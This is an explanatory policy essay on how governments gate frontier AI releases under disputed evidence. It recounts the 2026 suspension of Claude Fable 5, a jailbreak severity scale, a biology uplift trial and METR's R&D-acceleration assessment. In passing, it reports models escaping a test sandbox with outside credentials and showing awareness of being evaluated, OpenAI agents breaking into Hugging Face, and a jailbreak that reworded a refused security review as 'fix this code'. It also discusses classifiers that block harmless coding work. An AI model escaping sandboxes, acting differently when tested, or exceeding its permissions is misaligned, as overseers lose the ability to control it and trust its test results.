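# How Regulators Should Gate the Deployment of Powerful AI Systems When Risk Evidence Is Disputed

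## What is a deployment gate, and what can people disagree about at one?

A deployment gate is a point at which a public authority can permit, delay, restrict or refuse the release of an AI system. Other industries have had gates for decades. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial results and approved the drug. The idea is recent for AI and concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Laws identify these models by training compute, spending or what they can do in tests.

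*Certified Safe* (2024) lists some of the people who asked for such a gate early on. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also wanted a licensing regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences that depended on testing, risk management and incident reporting. By late 2026, the US federal government had a looser mix of voluntary testing, informal requests and occasional orders.

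### From finished training to public release

A newly trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, on the developer's own computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stages that follow. Researchers first study the model in sandboxes, which are sealed test environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and then it goes to outside customers. A safety review separates each stage from the next, and OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

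Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 went through the whole process in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside evaluators tested the model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design. Anthropic then released it under two names, with different safeguards against misuse. The public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has classifiers that look for high-risk requests. If a user asks for code to exploit a software flaw, the classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply for it through verification programmes.

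A public authority could step in at several points along this road, with very different amounts of power:

- Notification: The developer must tell the authority about the model or its test results, and may then go ahead. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, worked this way for certain large models, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?*
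- Testing: The authority examines the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has agreements with five developers and has run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what lies underneath.
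- Pre-market approval: The developer may not release the model until the authority has said yes.
- Conditions: The authority lets the model out, but only to certain users or with certain safeguards.
- Emergency order: The authority suspends or restricts a system for a limited time because of an urgent risk, as the US government did in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, days after its release.
- Recall: The authority withdraws a product already in use. This works for a model that runs on the developer's servers. It fails once a developer has published the weights, because nobody can call back the copies, a point that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

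Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with the power to veto a launch, and argue that the two powers reinforce each other. The regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely.

A gate at public release can also come too late. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues for licensing development as well as deployment, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first.

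A gate's legal status can differ from how it works in practice. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. For those few weeks, the voluntary review worked much like pre-market approval with conditions.

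### The evidence that reaches the decision-maker

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, including whether it can do harmful tasks. In one Anthropic evaluation, Mythos 5.2 had to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published. Help Net Security reported that it found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

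Testers separately check whether safeguards stop users from getting at those capabilities. They look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic tested the first Fable model with an internal red team (people who play the attacker) and a bounty for outsiders who found holes, and more than 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak. This evidence is useful but weaker than it sounds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that red teams often miss flaws, and that results vary with the team's make-up, its tools and the number of attempts.

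Human trials measure what people achieve with the model's help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from one such trial, in which teams worked for up to 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 thought the task impossible in that time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. But the graders gave every team's report 3 out of 10 or less for feasibility.

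Incident reports record what has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This kind of evidence is strong because it comes from real use, but much of it arrives after deployment.

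Expert forecasts cover what nobody can test in advance, such as how attackers will adapt over the next two years. One forecasting technique is the Delphi method, in which organisers give a panel a series of questionnaires and look for consensus.

A safety case combines these elements into the developer's structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the technique in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and uses it from the start of development to decommissioning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that criminals cannot get working attack code from the public version, and the evidence might be those 1,000 hours of testing. In the argument, the developer has to explain why criminals would fail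 if the paid testers did, and a sceptic will usually challenge this step.

### Four kinds of dispute

People can disagree about what a test showed. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to complete without escaping it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version. The newer model may keep within its limits better, or it may more often detect that it is being tested. Help Net Security reported that both 5.2 versions expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

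People who agree on a test result may still disagree about what it implies outside the laboratory. The bacteriophage reports scored badly on feasibility, but a malicious group might have months instead of 16 hours. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the same method would give advance warning of a model that did. The gap between tests and use can sometimes be measured. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original versions, even though their benchmark scores were similar.

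Then there is the question of how much risk the system adds. Marginal risk is the risk beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen looks alarming until one learns that the same facts are on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues, writing about models with published weights, set out six steps for judging this:

1. Name the threat and the likely attackers.
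2. Establish how much of that risk exists already.
3. Establish what defences exist already.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk on top.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They applied the steps themselves and judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

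The finding on software flaws was about the models of early 2024 and is now dated. By November 2026, a security firm was telling Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. The baseline matters as much as the date. If each developer compares its model with a rival's latest release, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising.

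The last kind of dispute is about how much risk is acceptable. When Fable 5 came out, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability barely helps the industry if only 200 organisations have it, whereas wide release lets defenders work as fast as attackers. Someone could accept all of that and still object to wide release, because an attack could hurt people whom the tool doesn't help.

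The first three disputes are about questions of fact, so more data can settle them, at least in principle. Testers can build tasks that a model cannot tell apart from ordinary work, follow what happens after a limited release, or compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. But some of these studies are slow or dangerous to run, and for harms without precedent there may be no sound way to assign a probability.

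People can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Suppose every expert agrees that a release would bring benefits worth $50 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, well below the benefit, so one official approves. Another refuses because she gives extra weight to a single ruinous loss, or because the hospitals that would suffer the attack see little of the $50 million. A further experiment might halve the estimated probability of an attack, but it would not settle how to weigh the loss. Developers now make this judgement for themselves, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking it before release.

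### Four choices and two errors

Every gate embodies four choices, whether or not its designers made them on purpose.

People can disagree about who decides, which could be an agency, a minister, a legislature or the developer. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and also sets the threshold. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that nobody outside can then catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors while agencies still make the final decision. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is at the other extreme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes outside audits overseen by a committee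 of each company's own board, with no new regulatory requirement.

People can also disagree about who carries the burden of proof. That side must supply the evidence and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A drug company must show the FDA that its product is safe and effective, so inconclusive evidence keeps the drug off the market. If a gate instead required the government to show that a model is dangerous, inconclusive evidence would allow the developer to release the model.

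The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be, which might be a reasonable suspicion, a better-than-even chance or near certainty. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy argues that officials should publish the standard they apply to AI models, even if the tests stay secret, so that a developer can predict whether its model will face review.

Finally, the default is what happens if the authority reaches no decision in time. The executive order mentions 30 days, but De Mooy writes that the GPT-5.6 episode showed nobody had defined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. She would allow the model's release at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Pre-market approval has the opposite default, since the product stays off the market if the authority doesn't decide. De Mooy would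 also limit officials to five outcomes, each with written reasons: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, or restriction.

These choices matter because a gate can wrongly approve a harmful system or wrongly refuse one whose benefits exceed its harms. Long delays or tight conditions can do some of the same damage as a wrongful refusal. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported OpenAI's complaint that the limits on GPT-5.6 kept it from developers, businesses and security professionals who could have used it.

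The standard of proof for refusing a system depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. Let p be the probability that the system is harmful, A the loss from wrongly approving it and R the loss from wrongly refusing it. Refusing has the lower expected loss when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × R, or equivalently when p is greater than R / (A + R). If the two errors are equally bad, the authority should refuse only when harm is more likely than not. If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad, it should refuse whenever p is above 10%. The precautionary principle, the view that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify failing to act against a serious possible harm, has most of its support in cases where A is very large.

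The harm from a wrongful approval and the harm from a wrongful refusal (R) are both hard to estimate, but R is also easy to overlook. People can usually name the victims of a wrongful approval, whereas a wrongful refusal may mean only that a flaw in some hospital's software goes unnoticed for another year. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not count what society loses when a developer holds a model back.

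## What happened when the US government suspended a model on contested evidence?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to switch the model off for all users worldwide. Access returned on July 1. Commerce did not publish the evidence behind its order. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, and much of the rest from unnamed officials and company insiders who talked to reporters.

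### Before the release

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive work, under Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to admit more companies, the White House said no, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had any legal authority to refuse, and noted that the European Union was pressing for access for its own firms. He thought formal review of the very strongest models could be good, but he expected the review to be improvised.

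The administration was meanwhile arguing over an executive order. An early draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The White House scrapped that version in May, and Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, made the review voluntary.

The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design the framework for early access of up to 30 days. The NSA director would use the benchmark to designate covered frontier models, and developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together. Under section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*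 (2026), warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the danger.

### Three days in public

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. The company had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

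On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so rivalry doesn't obviously explain the call. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was given no further details.

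The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule requires, as Lawfare explained. Commerce had often sent these letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but using one to restrict access to an AI model was new.

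The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter and found both uses novel. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. But in three earlier opinions, Commerce had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The other was a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from all countries.

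Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* added that the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the statute limits court review of export controls.

### What did the jailbreak unlock?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon paper. Anthropic had sent it to her and asked for her opinion, so she is not a fully neutral judge, though she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee.

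Moussouris describes the researchers' method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (an older Anthropic line) to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that no developer can block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

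On June 12, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is compatible with Moussouris's account, because a script that tests a repair may have to trigger the flaw first, but such a script could also help an attacker begin developing an attack.

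Anthropic's main defence concerned marginal risk. It tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the June 12 suspension took away no capability that attackers could not immediately get from other models.

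The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic named the models but gave no prompts or success rates. Without the prompts, readers cannot tell whether the testers told the models where to look, which would make the flaws easier to find. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's sample. An official could accept every result and still worry that "fix this code", applied to a bank's software, would reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but a sample of known and planted flaws is a poor test for that capability.

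### What did the government know?

The government's case is much harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it.

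CAISI's view is known only from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say when they ran these tests. If CAISI did reach that view of the original safeguards, the government's own testers thought highly of the protections in place when Lutnick signed the letter. Those protections may still have been too weak, since a more capable model needs stronger ones. CAISI could clear this up by publishing its results, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre has stopped publishing research. CAISI has also lost its director and changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

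Officials may have been worried about more than the jailbreak. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could harden its own defences first. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address this concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and it concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

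Others suspected politics. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether the order was based on objective security concerns or "something else". Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". Anthropic was already in court with the Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the model, whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, and what it would take to lift the order. These were the right questions because the answers would have shown whether the order was based on a security judgement or a grudge.

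The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of what Amazon's technique unlocked. Whether a model with these capabilities should have been on general release in June is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it is secret.

### The terms of return

Lutnick relented in two steps. In a letter of June 26, he dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users had it back the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

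Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This figure covers only the technique as Amazon described it, and doesn't show how well the classifier works against an attacker who rewords the request.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this "safety margin" and not dangerous behaviour. Fable 5 already had the widest margin of any Anthropic model.

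Anthropic itself said the Amazon technique had given attackers nothing new. On that account, the repair made the model less useful and added little safety. Moussouris complained afterwards of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The trade-off is more reasonable to anyone who thinks the technique was dangerous.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to help the testers, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. It said rules like these should eventually become law and apply equally to every frontier developer.

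### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had argued about a jailbreak without any agreed way of saying how bad it was. Anthropic therefore began work on a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The early draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

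- Capability gain: How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
- Breadth: On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An assessor may raise the total for special reasons, such as a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, but may not lower it.

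If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably score at or near the bottom of this scale. Someone who believes that "fix this code" draws out flaws that weaker models miss would score it higher for capability gain, and might raise the total because, as Moussouris says, nobody can properly fix the jailbreak. The scale is useful for showing exactly where the two sides would disagree, but it can't settle which is right. It also doesn't bind the government, and the companies drafting it have products that it would rate.

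### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House had requested a staggered release, at the urging of the national cyber director's staff and the science and technology policy office, according to Quartz (2026).

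OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and the model's capabilities to the government before the launch. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company's announcement, in which OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, so OpenAI lost about two weeks, while Anthropic lost nineteen days. No one has published a finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous.

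In early August the administration finished the framework that Trump had ordered in June, and told companies that it would not publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, a developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and have asked companies for near-final versions.

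The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. An official told The Next Web that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who counted as a trusted partner. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) noted that firms may not volunteer for a voluntary review if they don't know what it involves. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

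Semafor's *View* column defends the secrecy. It argues that the government has little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair reason to classify the tests but a weaker reason to hide the procedure. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

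The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unreleased on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether companies under the framework may still share models with foreign governments. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had reported that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. If there was a bar on sharing, it did not last, because the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November.

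The government publishes neither the list of covered models nor the results, so outsiders can't tell which releases have gone through the review. The latest official news is about the separate accord that companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31.

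### Is it licensing?

Within a day of the shutdown, a person familiar with the events told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would no longer cross the White House. Adam Conner has since done the most to spread the phrase "de facto licensing", both in his October article and in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote as a vice president of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because OpenAI agreed to its "voluntary" delay two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review, and sees two recent bills as early attempts at this.

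Kessler came close to confirming the argument. When asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's pathway. Section 3(c) of the order remains in force, but it restricts only what officials may build under that section, and Lutnick had relied on export law instead.

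The phrase still makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is, because an applicant for a licence normally knows what to file and eventually gets a decision. Carpenter and Ezell describe approval regulation as combining the power to require testing with the power to veto. The government showed in June that it had the veto, but testing remained optional.

### The four choices

Responsibility for these decisions shifted repeatedly. On June 2, Trump assigned the NSA director to designate dangerous models. Ten days later, the Commerce secretary suspended a model by letter. Two White House offices handled GPT-5.6, and the August framework involves officials from across the administration. Anthropic had told the government its release date several times, but no official was responsible for approving the release, so the lack of an objection gave the company no protection.

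On June 12 the burden of proof moved from the government, which had needed a reason to intervene, to Anthropic, which now had to satisfy Commerce that its safeguards were adequate. One argument for this is that a developer knows its model best. But Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the order took effect, and a company can't rebut a report if it has to guess which one the government means.

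Nobody outside the government knows what standard of proof it applied. The export rule requires an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence, and Lutnick did not say how he had measured that risk. Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release a frontier model. That is probably true of a permanent ban, but a short pause needs less evidence. Suppose an attack would do as much damage as 100 days without the model. Weighing the two errors as before, a one-day suspension is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents the attack is above about 1% (1/101). For a 19-day suspension, the chance must be above about 16% (19/119). The real harms are unknown, but an official who suspends a model on thin evidence needs better evidence the longer the order lasts.

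The order also reversed the default. Before June 12, developers could release a model unless someone stopped them. Afterwards, Fable 5 stayed off until Lutnick chose to lift the order, which had no expiry date or published conditions for lifting it. If the order had lapsed after seven days unless Commerce renewed it with written reasons, the department would have had to explain by June 19 what the Amazon report showed, or let the model return.

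## Why do qualified people disagree about how dangerous a model is?

Outsiders could not judge the Amazon jailbreak report in June because almost none had read it. But experts also disagree about public evidence. For example, researchers have published a large biology experiment with full statistics, and a sceptic and a worried official can both quote it accurately to support their views.

### A trial with 153 novices

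Language models beat experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models also help beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a fully equipped lab to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

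A statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

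How reassuring this is depends on the trial's statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer people finished in both groups, so the trial had much less power than planned. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

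The other results suggest a small benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. On cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

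The most natural reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at best and a fivefold effect is very unlikely. People who accept this can still disagree about the danger, because it also depends on how many people attempt such a thing. A 1.4-fold increase is a small worry if two people a decade try, and a larger one if two hundred do.

### Anthropic's lower weapons threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had earlier with Claude Opus 5.

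Anthropic treated Opus 4 as dangerous without having confirmed that it was. In the 2025 *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the company reported that it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help with such weapons, and it released the model under stricter safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID. Participants in the trial began using Opus 4, among other models, a few weeks later.

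Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. Hong and colleagues asked whether they could show that models help novices, and Anthropic asked whether it could rule this out. For the main outcome, the trial's 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the answer to both questions is no. On the same data, Opus 4 would pass if a regulator had to prove that the model helps, but fail if Anthropic had to prove that it doesn't.

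The people and the models differ too. Opus 5.5 came out about a year after the trial ended. Someone with a basic technical background may get more from a model than a novice does, because she can recognise a bad answer. In the trial, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and many participants may not have known enough to notice. But participants also didn't have to do some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

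A sceptic could fairly object that "cannot rule out" is a standard no developer will ever meet. By a common sample-size formula, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need between 400 and 500 people in each group, about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The models would be out of date by the time the trial was finished.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

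Biologists can at least argue over a public experiment, but most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development is inside the companies. The worry is that each model will help build the next one faster, until dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic has set a threshold for this acceleration at two years of progress in one year. It plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reaches that threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

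METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

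The public part of the case comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz. Anthropic's figure, in its system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the gap to having included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Statistical choices make a bigger difference. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

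The philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores differently. Mythos was trained in a much larger run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and after allowing for this he put the acceleration at about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR's main reason was in the evidence Anthropic had redacted, not in the unredacted benchmark trend. Rodriguez, who recounts the exchange, thinks Ord has a fair point about the scores. Neither side can settle the matter in public because Ord cannot examine the evidence that METR found most persuasive.

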